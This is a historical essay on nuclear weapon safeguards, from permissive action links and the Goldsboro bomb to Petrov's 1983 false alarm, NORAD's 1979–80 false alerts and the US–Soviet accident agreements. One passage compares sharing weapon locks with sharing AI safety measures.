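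The existing precautions were weakest here. The main one was the two-man rule, which forbids leaving anyone alone with a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2022) counts the rule among the report's recommendations, but the engineers listed it as a procedure already in effect, along with safety wires and seals on critical switches. A second person can catch a mistake or stop a colleague who has become insane, but is less useful if he agrees with his colleague. The engineers noted that the danger now included groups who wanted the weapon to explode.

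They therefore recommended coded control for all weapons on ready alert and all weapons with non-American forces. A coded switch in a critical circuit inside the weapon would prevent a crew from arming it until someone elsewhere supplied the code. The engineers thought this could also restore the purpose of the two-man rule where one man operated a weapon system alone, because the person with the code would in effect be the second man.

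They also wanted to make the weapons more resistant to tampering and to restrict the technical manuals. The restriction was Stevens's idea. He feared that a bad actor could learn too much from such thorough manuals.

Another recommendation was to find ways of quickly destroying or disabling a weapon, without a nuclear explosion, before it fell into unfriendly hands. But blowing up one weapon in an emergency might set off others stored beside it, a danger weapon scientists called POPCORN. Los Alamos scientists studied it in 1960 and again in 1975, when a letter to the AEC conceded that "there may be a problem".

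### Kennedy's order and its price

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to review the technical options and costs of what officials then called permissive links. Wiesner reported on May 29, 1962, and on June 6 Kennedy signed *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160. Wiesner's report was attached to the memorandum.

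Wiesner distinguished four things that a lock might be for, each technically harder than the last:

- stopping an individual psychotic
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it

He thought that existing measures had at least partly achieved the first aim. The last was out of reach until engineers could build a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to get around the lock. He did not choose among the aims. He asked how useful the best available equipment would be and how fast the government could install it, and priced five programs:

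| Weapons to receive locks | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads for Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| The same, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
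| The same, plus weapons on American systems in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the most expensive option. Locking only the allies' weapons would have cost less than half as much, but it would have left American crews with unlocked bombs and made American distrust of the allies obvious. He told McNamara to consult Rusk on the political problems of having both locked and unlocked weapons in Europe. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks. In March 1963 the government gave the program the highest national priority (US National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

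Wiesner admitted that the equipment left "something to be desired". Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On bombs that were hard to modify, technicians would cover the socket for the arming plug with a mechanical combination lock. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, the plan was to keep the arming plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that soldiers might carry close to the front line.

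Even so, he expected these locks to give "probably decisive" protection against individual psychotics, and said they "would certainly deter unauthorized use" by troops holding the weapons. This is deterrence by denial, because a soldier who knows he cannot arm a bomb has little reason to try. A lock can therefore work even on someone who fears no punishment, such as Iklé's madman, as long as somebody else holds the code.

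### How a permissive action link works

The locks went through several names before "permissive action link", or PAL, became standard. In outline, a PAL works like this:

1. The weapon sits in storage or on alert with its coded switch locked. While the switch is locked, the crew cannot arm the weapon.
2. A headquarters holds the code. When someone with authority orders the weapon's use, the headquarters releases the code to the unit.
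3. A member of the unit enters the code, at the weapon itself or, with some bombs, through a controller in the cockpit.
4. If the code is correct, the switch allows arming. The crew must still arm and deliver the weapon, and its other safety devices must still operate in their normal order.

Later types mostly gave commanders more choice in how they used the codes. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) lists the types in service. Its catalogue date is probably a few years too early, because it mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. Category A, on the Pershing missile's warhead, and Category B, which worked with a controller in the cockpit, each had one four-digit code. Category D accepted any of six six-digit codes, which allowed what the list calls selective unlocking, presumably meaning that a commander could release some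 weapons and keep others locked. Some artillery shells, demolition charges and short-range missiles still had five-digit mechanical combination locks.

More recent designs reportedly encrypt some of the information the weapon needs to fire, and disable the weapon if someone tampers with it. That would partly achieve the aim that Wiesner thought unachievable in 1962.

The State Department's list calls PALs supplements to administrative controls. The description is apt because a PAL checks only whether someone has entered the right code, not whether they obtained it properly. It also doesn't stop a valid order given for a bad reason. If a president believed a false alarm and released the codes, the locks would open as designed.

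A lock on a warhead does not prevent the missile from being launched. Stevens worried about this in the 1980s, when the Army was preparing to deploy the Pershing II in Europe. The missile's computerized launch exercises ran a countdown that stopped one second before takeoff, and Stevens thought the arrangements could allow a deliberate unauthorized launch. He formally dissented from the Army's plan. An Army captain, John Wagner, found a remedy: a safety device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal to operate.

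A missile with a locked warhead might land without a nuclear explosion, but nobody watching it on radar would know that, so the launch could still start an accidental war. A milder case occurred in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a non-nuclear supersonic missile into Pakistan. The incident ended without a war.

### Sensors and switches against accidents

Other devices, which need no code, guard against fires, crashes and mistakes. Most of them test whether the weapon is in conditions that resemble real use.

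In a ballistic missile, for example, an environmental sensing device keeps a circuit open until it detects the acceleration of a launch. A warhead in a burning storehouse doesn't accelerate that way, so the circuit should stay open. A simpler device, the arm/safe switch, blocks arming until the crew deliberately moves it from "safe" to "arm".

Sandia's engineers kept sources of energy apart from the detonators, and designed detonators that needed far more energy than a stray signal was likely to supply. They also required arming signals to arrive in a particular order. The usual standard was at least two arming signals from independent sources, so that one failure could not arm a bomb.

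These devices offer little protection against a crew that launches a missile without orders, because their sensors would detect a normal flight. A PAL has the opposite weakness, since it was not designed to withstand a crash. However, the engineers expected their recommendations on deliberate acts to help against accidental ones too.

### Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, four days after Kennedy took office, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. Each had a yield of about 4 megatons (4 million tons of TNT). The National Security Archive has published two Sandia reports on the accident, which trace how far each bomb got through its arming sequence.

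As the aircraft broke up, centrifugal forces pulled the lanyards connecting it to one of the bombs, much as a deliberate release would have. The bomb's 100-foot parachute opened. Several devices operated, including a thermal battery, which supplies a weapon's electrical power. The bomb landed almost intact.

The crew had not armed the bomb. Its arm/safe switch, which the Archive identifies as the T-249, was at "safe", which prevented a detonation. The bomb otherwise went through its normal arming sequence as it fell. The other bomb's parachute did not open, so it did not get as far through the sequence.

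Sandia later concluded that this one control was all that had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". The switch worked as its engineers had intended, but the bomb was supposed to have several independent barriers, and the crash had removed nearly all of them together. A bomb thrown from a disintegrating aircraft falls much like one dropped on purpose, so the devices that responded to release and descent operated as they would have over a target. The switch was different because it depended on a decision by the crew, which the breakup of the aircraft did not reproduce.

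Some safety experts already thought it was "too easy to arm a bomb" from the cockpit. Strategic Air Command's bombers later received an additional control, the T-380 readiness switch, mounted away from the T-249. A second crew member had to use it to confirm that the crew meant to release a nuclear bomb, which applied the two-man rule to arming the weapon itself.

Kennedy's 1962 order covered only weapons for NATO, so it did not apply to bombers on American soil. A coded switch might have given the Goldsboro bomb one more barrier, but an accident can defeat several safeguards at once, so adding another may add less protection than it seems to.

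Engineers later looked for protection that did not depend on predicting every kind of accident, and they enclosed the arming and firing components behind a barrier against stray electricity. The only way through is a "strong link", a tough switch that stays open until it receives the proper arming signal. A "weak link" inside is meant to fail early in a fire or crash, so that the weapon can no longer fire by the time the strong link gives way. Weaver describes the testing, modeling and analysis that laboratories now use to check such designs. Even an inert bomb can endanger the people who recover it. In December 1964, a warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of a Minuteman missile silo in South Dakota, and Sandia's staff thought careless handling afterwards could have caused a serious mishap.

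### Resistance in the armed forces

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were concerned that permissive action links would reduce readiness, the "always" in the always/never problem. A crew that never received its code could not fire, even if the order was lawful.

Wiesner answered that any level of command could hold the code, and that it could reach anyone an order to fire could reach. If circumstances demanded, the government could give the code to the American custodian in the field and restore the previous level of readiness. He also thought the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. But once the custodian had the code, the lock would no longer restrain him, and commanders would be most likely to ask for the code in a crisis.

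Sandia's engineers took the military objection seriously, warning that a coded system might let an enemy disable much of the American arsenal, by subversion if not by attack. They also denied that safety always came at the expense of readiness, arguing that safer weapons could make it acceptable to keep more of them ready to fire. That should have appealed to commanders, but it also means a good lock could lead a government to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

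Some of the resistance came from pride. Sandia staff called environmental sensing devices "goofproofers" when explaining them to the Air Force, because the devices protected against mistakes by weapon handlers. Stevens recalled that the officers "bluntly informed" Sandia's managers that the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel, and the engineers went back to using the original name.

The Navy's objection was more practical. A submarine that was out of contact, or whose headquarters an enemy had destroyed, might never receive the code it needed to use its missiles. For years the Navy had insisted that nuclear weapons on its ships have a removable component, which the local commander would hold until he needed the weapon. Stevens writes that the resulting delay became "intolerable" for missiles on submarines. These missiles also stayed outside the PAL program.

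The submarine force was the best able to survive a first strike, but its weapons had no locks, so crews had to provide much of the protection against unauthorized use themselves. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could have caused an unauthorized launch. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay, an AEC official, thought they were inadequate. The Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy agreed with him. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got a raise.

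Sandia had less success with older bombs. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of the laboratory, signed a letter warning that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed retirement or modification. Officials at the Pentagon and the AEC responded mainly with what Stevens called "delaying actions". Sandia's staff then began showing officials a board of weapon parts that they had burned and crushed. Some officials were furious and saw the display as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile. Concern over another weapon, the short-range attack missile carried by B-52s, became urgent only after a senator took an interest and the *Washington Post* reported on it. In 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

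### The Minuteman codes

The best-known dispute over nuclear locks concerns the Minuteman, the American intercontinental missile that entered service in 1962. In August 1963 the Defense Department was still putting off a decision on locks for the missile until it had a feasibility report (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, US Department of Defense, 1963).

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded the disarmament movement Global Zero, alleged in a 2004 essay that the Air Force had installed locks and then set every code to eight zeros. He said commanders worried more about delays in launching than about an unauthorized launch. News reports revived the story in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether it was true. The military told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon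 Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches on the launch-enabling panel would be at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist had no step for entering a different number. Blair wrote that the crews knew this setting and that the missiles would not accept a launch command without it. A 1978 checklist, however, included a step for inserting an unlock code.

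The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a code. The Air Force's statement could be literally true if the zeros were only a resting position for switches that nobody used as a lock. More importantly, the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which Blair also quotes, is strong evidence that the enabling code was kept in the underground launch center with the crews it was meant to restrain, whatever its digits were. To end the center's "independent launch capability", the command had to remove the code from the center and arrange to send it with a launch order.

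The change grew out of an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, who would have to go on duty more often, so it decided to let one member of each pair sleep during a shift. This relaxed the two-man rule, and the new panels were meant to compensate. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rule, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. If so, crews were breaking the rule for years while the lock on Minuteman was also ineffective. Today the codes for enabling and launching the missiles come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

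Outside codes would not have solved every problem in the early missiles. According to the 1962 manual for crews, one type of alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch were already met and that one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. The prescribed response would prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the remaining option was to park a truck on the silo's lid and hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid slid open.

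### Sharing locks with rivals

The United States had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. For a similar reason, the businessman in Schelling's example buys his distrusted partner a padlock for their shared vault. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the new safeguards in a public speech, partly for a Soviet audience. Disclosing that the locks existed and why a government might want them revealed very little about how to build a bomb.

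Later requests were harder to grant. In the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with PALs, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001 it helped Pakistan with other aspects of nuclear security but withheld PAL technology. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes much of the difference to the complexity of the technology. A government can explain the idea of a combination lock in a speech, but an advanced PAL is part of the warhead's design, so teaching another country to build one takes long cooperation between specialists and may reveal secrets about the weapon. The recipient may also suspect that a foreign lock contains a hidden way to disable its arsenal.

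RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats PALs as a precedent for AI. The United States may again be safer if its competitor's systems are safer, and experts who already know one another may find it easier to cooperate later. But helping to make Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable, so RAND considers it safer to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on topics such as risk management protocols and incident reporting.

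That caution makes sense where the same technique makes a system both safer and more useful. Safety and usefulness were not fully separate even for nuclear weapons, since Sandia's engineers had argued that a safer weapon could be kept at higher readiness. But the Kennedy administration could describe a lock without describing the bomb. Whether an AI developer can share a safeguard without also sharing ways to improve a model depends on the safeguard. A rule that two people must approve access to a powerful model is easy to share, while a training method that makes the model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful as a product or a weapon.

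## False warnings of attack and the Petrov case

Locks on weapons cannot stop a leader who believes a false alarm, so preventing an accidental war depends on the people who judge the warning. The best known of them is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer during the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command center south of Moscow that controlled Oko ("Eye"), a group of satellites that watched American missile fields for launches. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack. Yuri Andropov, who led the country by 1983, had told his officers when he was head of the KGB that their main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive. On September 1, a Soviet fighter had shot down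 a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, after ground controllers confused it with an American reconnaissance plane.

Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren went off and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov sat unable to move for a few seconds. Then he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

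By his own account, Petrov told headquarters that the alarm was false, so at least one officer above him knew that something had happened. In many retellings, however, he tells nobody. The BBC's introduction says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) says he waited for more evidence instead of alerting them.

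Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected the United States to start a war with a massive attack, not with five missiles, and he had what he described to RFE/RL as "a funny feeling in my gut". He also distrusted the system, which was new and had been rushed into service. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. The strength of the alert bothered him too, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that it could have passed them all under the conditions that night. Other specialists told him they had registered no missiles.

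The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it might seem. A missile from the United States takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Soviet radars could detect it only after it rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. If Petrov called headquarters in the first several minutes, as his 23-minute wait afterward suggests, the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. He was never certain that the alarm was false, and later put the odds at 50-50.

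### Sunlight on high clouds

Oko's sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against space, but not against the Earth. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the satellites therefore flew in highly elliptical orbits, from which they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the planet. Each satellite could do this for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites.

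The system formally entered combat service in 1982, after a poor start. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried explosives that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground. By the time engineers removed this feature in 1983, the explosives had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) concluded in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the alarm. That night, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana directly between it and the sun. Oko's designers had chosen the shallow viewing angle partly so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight. But high clouds have less air above them to absorb it, and near the autumn equinox they could reflect a concentrated beam toward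 the satellite. As successive clouds reflected the sun, the computer counted each reflection as a launch. A program meant to filter out reflections failed.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess. According to the Chatham House account, Petrov checked the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they matched. That fits the theory badly, because a mirror-like reflection toward one satellite should have missed the others. Either the detail is wrong or something broader than a single reflection was happening. The Soviet response fits the theory better. In 1984 the Soviet Union placed an early-warning satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it viewed the American missile fields from a different angle. Sunlight was unlikely to cause false readings at both angles at once.

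### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

According to the BBC article, Soviet retaliation would have been "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983 if Petrov had reported an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that he "almost certainly averted a nuclear disaster".

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who helped work out the sunlight explanation, accepts Petrov's account of the night but rejects the popular assumption about what would have come next. That assumption depends on a Soviet policy of launch on warning. He thinks the Soviet Union had no such policy and that its geography would have made one impossible anyway. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate with the missiles and submarines that survived. During the 1980s they began to prepare for launch under attack, which means firing the remaining missiles after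 the first enemy warheads have landed but before the rest arrive. Under either plan, Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching.

Podvig also points out that Petrov did not control the alarm. When the computer classified a signal as a launch, it automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. At least three higher command centers would have assessed it: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognized the mistake. If they had all missed it, the most drastic step the General Staff and the political leaders could have taken was to issue a "preliminary command", which would have made the forces ready to retaliate without launching anything.

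His earlier history of the warning system supports this view. Soviet planners required Oko to detect an attack large enough to threaten their ability to retaliate, but not isolated launches, and five missiles were too few to pose that threat.

The best case for Petrov's importance holds even if the Soviet Union would not have launched on warning. The officers above him had little time and probably knew less than he did about Oko's faults. He told the BBC that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". Forden and colleagues thought the alarm might have gone to his superiors automatically, because Petrov recalled the General Staff apparently calling him for more information, but this is not settled. If the General Staff was relying on his advice, a mistaken confirmation could have led to the preliminary command, which Chatham House describes as unlocking the chain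 of command so that it is ready for a launch order. American intelligence might then have noticed Soviet forces preparing for war, and American forces might have gone on alert in response, giving each side real evidence that the other was getting ready.

Soviet leaders might also have departed from their plans. Podvig's history shows that the 1972 design for an integrated warning system was meant to make launch on warning possible, so they knew of the idea. But by his account the system never became good enough to support it.

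On balance, Podvig's case is stronger. A war that night would have required several more mistakes and probably a break with Soviet plans. Petrov more likely kept a false alarm from causing a nuclear alert than from causing a war, though an alert would itself have been dangerous in September 1983.

Podvig still gives Petrov a good deal of credit for making the right decision under stress. He says it took courage, because Oko's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals. Petrov also could not know what his superiors would do. Podvig adds that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's certainty that somebody higher up would have caught the error, unless he means that nobody knows how far the alert would have gone first. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with Petrov,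 and accounts differ on whether senior officials discussed the alarm at the time.

Petrov was inconsistent about his role. "Nonsense! I was just doing my job," he told TIME in 2015, and in a 2004 interview that Russia Matters quotes, he said foreigners exaggerated his heroism. But he also told the BBC that his superiors were lucky he was on shift. He thought any of his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. The army first praised him and then reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for faulty equipment.

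### How likely was the alarm to be real?

Petrov's reasoning can be put into numbers. The inputs here are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the chance of an American attack that night, before any alarm, was 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that Oko would detect 90 percent of real attacks, and that it gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

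(0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 percent. It may be easier to picture 100 million such nights. There would be 1,000 attacks, and Oko would detect 900 of them. It would also produce about 100,000 false alarms. Even with a fairly accurate system, more than 99 percent of alarms would be false, because attacks are so rare.

Petrov's point about the five missiles lowers the figure further. If only 1 real attack in 100 would look that small, only 9 of the 900 detected attacks would resemble what he saw, and the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.009 percent. This assumes that false alarms always show just a few missiles. If only half of them did, the chance would double to about 0.018 percent. Petrov also distrusted the new system. If it gave a false alarm every 100 nights instead of every 1,000, the original 0.9 percent would fall to about 0.09 percent.

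International tension changes the starting point, the chance of attack before the alarm:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance if only 1 real attack in 100 would look this small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 8% |

The same warning can therefore justify little concern in a quiet year and near panic in a crisis. At a 47 percent chance of a real attack, a leader who would lose twice as much by wrongly waiting as by wrongly launching would do better to launch. Petrov's 50-50 estimate looks much too pessimistic on these assumptions. To reach it after allowing for the small number of missiles, he would have needed to think, before the alarm, that there was a 1 in 10 chance of attack that night. More likely, he thought the warning system was more reliable than assumed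 here, or he was describing how the decision felt.

A crisis can also give leaders more alarms to judge. Barrett notes that in calm times operators can usually resolve a minor ambiguous signal before anyone has to act on it. In a crisis, leaders may think they have to decide before their weapons are destroyed, so they also have to judge signals that operators have not yet resolved. More false alarms should make leaders more skeptical of each one, but only if they realize how many are false.

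Even a small number of missiles can cause alarm. A Norwegian research rocket got high-level attention in Moscow in 1995, apparently because a lone missile could have been the start of an attack meant to disable Russian electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

### The American alarm of November 1979

Judging by the size of the attack, as Petrov did, would not have exposed the false alarm at NORAD, the air defense command, on November 9, 1979. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the displays showed an all-out Soviet attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning also appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

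The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints a story about that night from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary. Gates heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him with a call at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Odom called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

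In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. A test simulation of an attack had got into NORAD's live display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. The satellites showed nothing either. Officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such discrepancies within a minute, because they received some data directly from the sensors. Within six minutes, Brown wrote, they had correctly judged the attack to be false.

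Later evidence is less comforting. According to headlines the National Security Archive drew from declassified records, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was writing to reassure the president, and NORAD's officers also told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start.

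Technicians were testing software on NORAD's own warning computers when the simulated attack somehow crossed into the regular display, so the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, is also slightly wrong. A letter from NORAD's commander, also published by the National Security Archive, shows that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person or the computer was at fault. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money.

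### The faulty chip of 1980

A failing 46-cent chip caused the alarms of the following summer. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes a false alert on June 3, 1980. At 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller soon sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then the display showed land-based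 missiles, while the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles.

Within minutes, officers at every command post concluded that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off anyway, after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

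Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. Bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had already installed a software fix to recognize a repeat, but it did not immediately identify the error, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The chip was still only the most likely cause. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin.

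Hart and Goldwater also reported that in 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about readings that might have been a threat to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officials. Two were the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms, and a third followed a training launch of real Soviet missiles. The fourth came on October 3, 1979, when a radar mistook a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Odom took the call that night too. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

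Four such conferences in 18 months is about one every 137 days. If false alarms come at that rate and the other illustrative inputs stay the same, an alarm serious enough to cause such a conference has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. The officers had good reason to be skeptical. But Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. An officer who has learned that alarms are nearly always false may be slow to recognize a real one, so the always/never problem applies to warning as well as to weapons.

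### Fixing the warning system

NORAD changed its routine messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero. It added checks for corrupted data and an alarm that sounded if the system transmitted a real warning. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which its staff previously could not see. To keep test data out of the live system, it built a test facility away from its headquarters. Officials approved that project in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. Congress's audit office put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities at more than $16 million (GAO 1985).

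These repairs addressed the faults that had already appeared. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, and relied on "human safeguards" to catch it. An earlier audit, GAO (1981), blamed deeper problems, including poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to NORAD's mission.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO later said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are compatible, since bombers with their engines running are still several decisions away from an attack. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan objected that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or at the same time as Soviet missile tests. The table above shows why. In a crisis,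 the officers would already have thought an attack more likely, and a Soviet test would have given their sensors a real launch to detect.

American false alarms also worried the Soviet Union. After the one in November 1979, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that there should be "no errors in such matters". A 1971 agreement already required each government to tell the other about certain incidents involving its warning system. When reporters asked whether an American alert might alarm Soviet duty officers and start a chain reaction, a US defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

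### Reasons to check and reasons to hurry

Fear of retaliation gave leaders on both sides a reason to check warnings, though it is hard to prove that this fear, rather than ordinary caution, shaped any particular decision. The Americans built their system to support checking, with satellites to detect the heat of a launch and radars to detect missiles in flight, so that operators could use one kind of sensor to catch errors in the other. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, the satellites' most important service by 2000 had been to assure policymakers that nobody had launched missiles.

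But commanders also had reason to hurry, because they needed to protect the forces that would retaliate. Soviet submarine missiles could have destroyed many American radars and command posts within minutes. Bombers on the ground would survive only if they took off in time, which is why Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the engines as prudent. In Gates's story, Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling Carter, but he was convinced that the United States had to hit back and told Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off. He thought Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide.

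Unlike the bombers, a missile cannot be recalled. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s when planners adopted an option to launch missiles while under attack, because it left less time to confirm that the attack was real. If Podvig is right that the Soviets planned to wait for the first explosions before launching, Petrov's superiors had more time than they do in the popular story.

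After June 1980, Strategic Air Command accepted a slightly slower response to warnings of attack. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new instructions, he usually had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting them.

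## The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement

NORAD's officers could check a warning against their own sensors, but they couldn't tell from those sensors whether a real launch was a mistake. Only the other government could explain that, and its explanation had to arrive in time and be believed. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other such explanations in a treaty usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. The treaty contains no threat of punishment.

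### From the hotline to the arms talks

The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts met in Geneva in 1958 without reaching any conclusions. By the summer of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had both suggested better communication between their leaders. But the Soviet Union would not separate this proposal from its larger disarmament program, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

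The Cuban missile crisis that October made the idea of a direct link urgent. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to use ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours. Kennedy's advisers received two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what he wanted. In December the United States proposed a direct link in a working paper on reducing the risk of war. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) explains the paper's reasoning that governments can mistake accidents or unauthorized acts for deliberate ones, and that in a crisis they may respond quickly and disproportionately.

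The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in April 1963, and the hotline opened on August 30. It connected teletype machines in the two capitals by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup.

The hotline let a leader explain an accident but did not oblige him to. That obligation came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where the two countries were negotiating limits on their missiles and missile defenses. Early discussions showed that both delegations worried about accidental war, so they set up two working groups, one on what the governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline, according to the US State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*.

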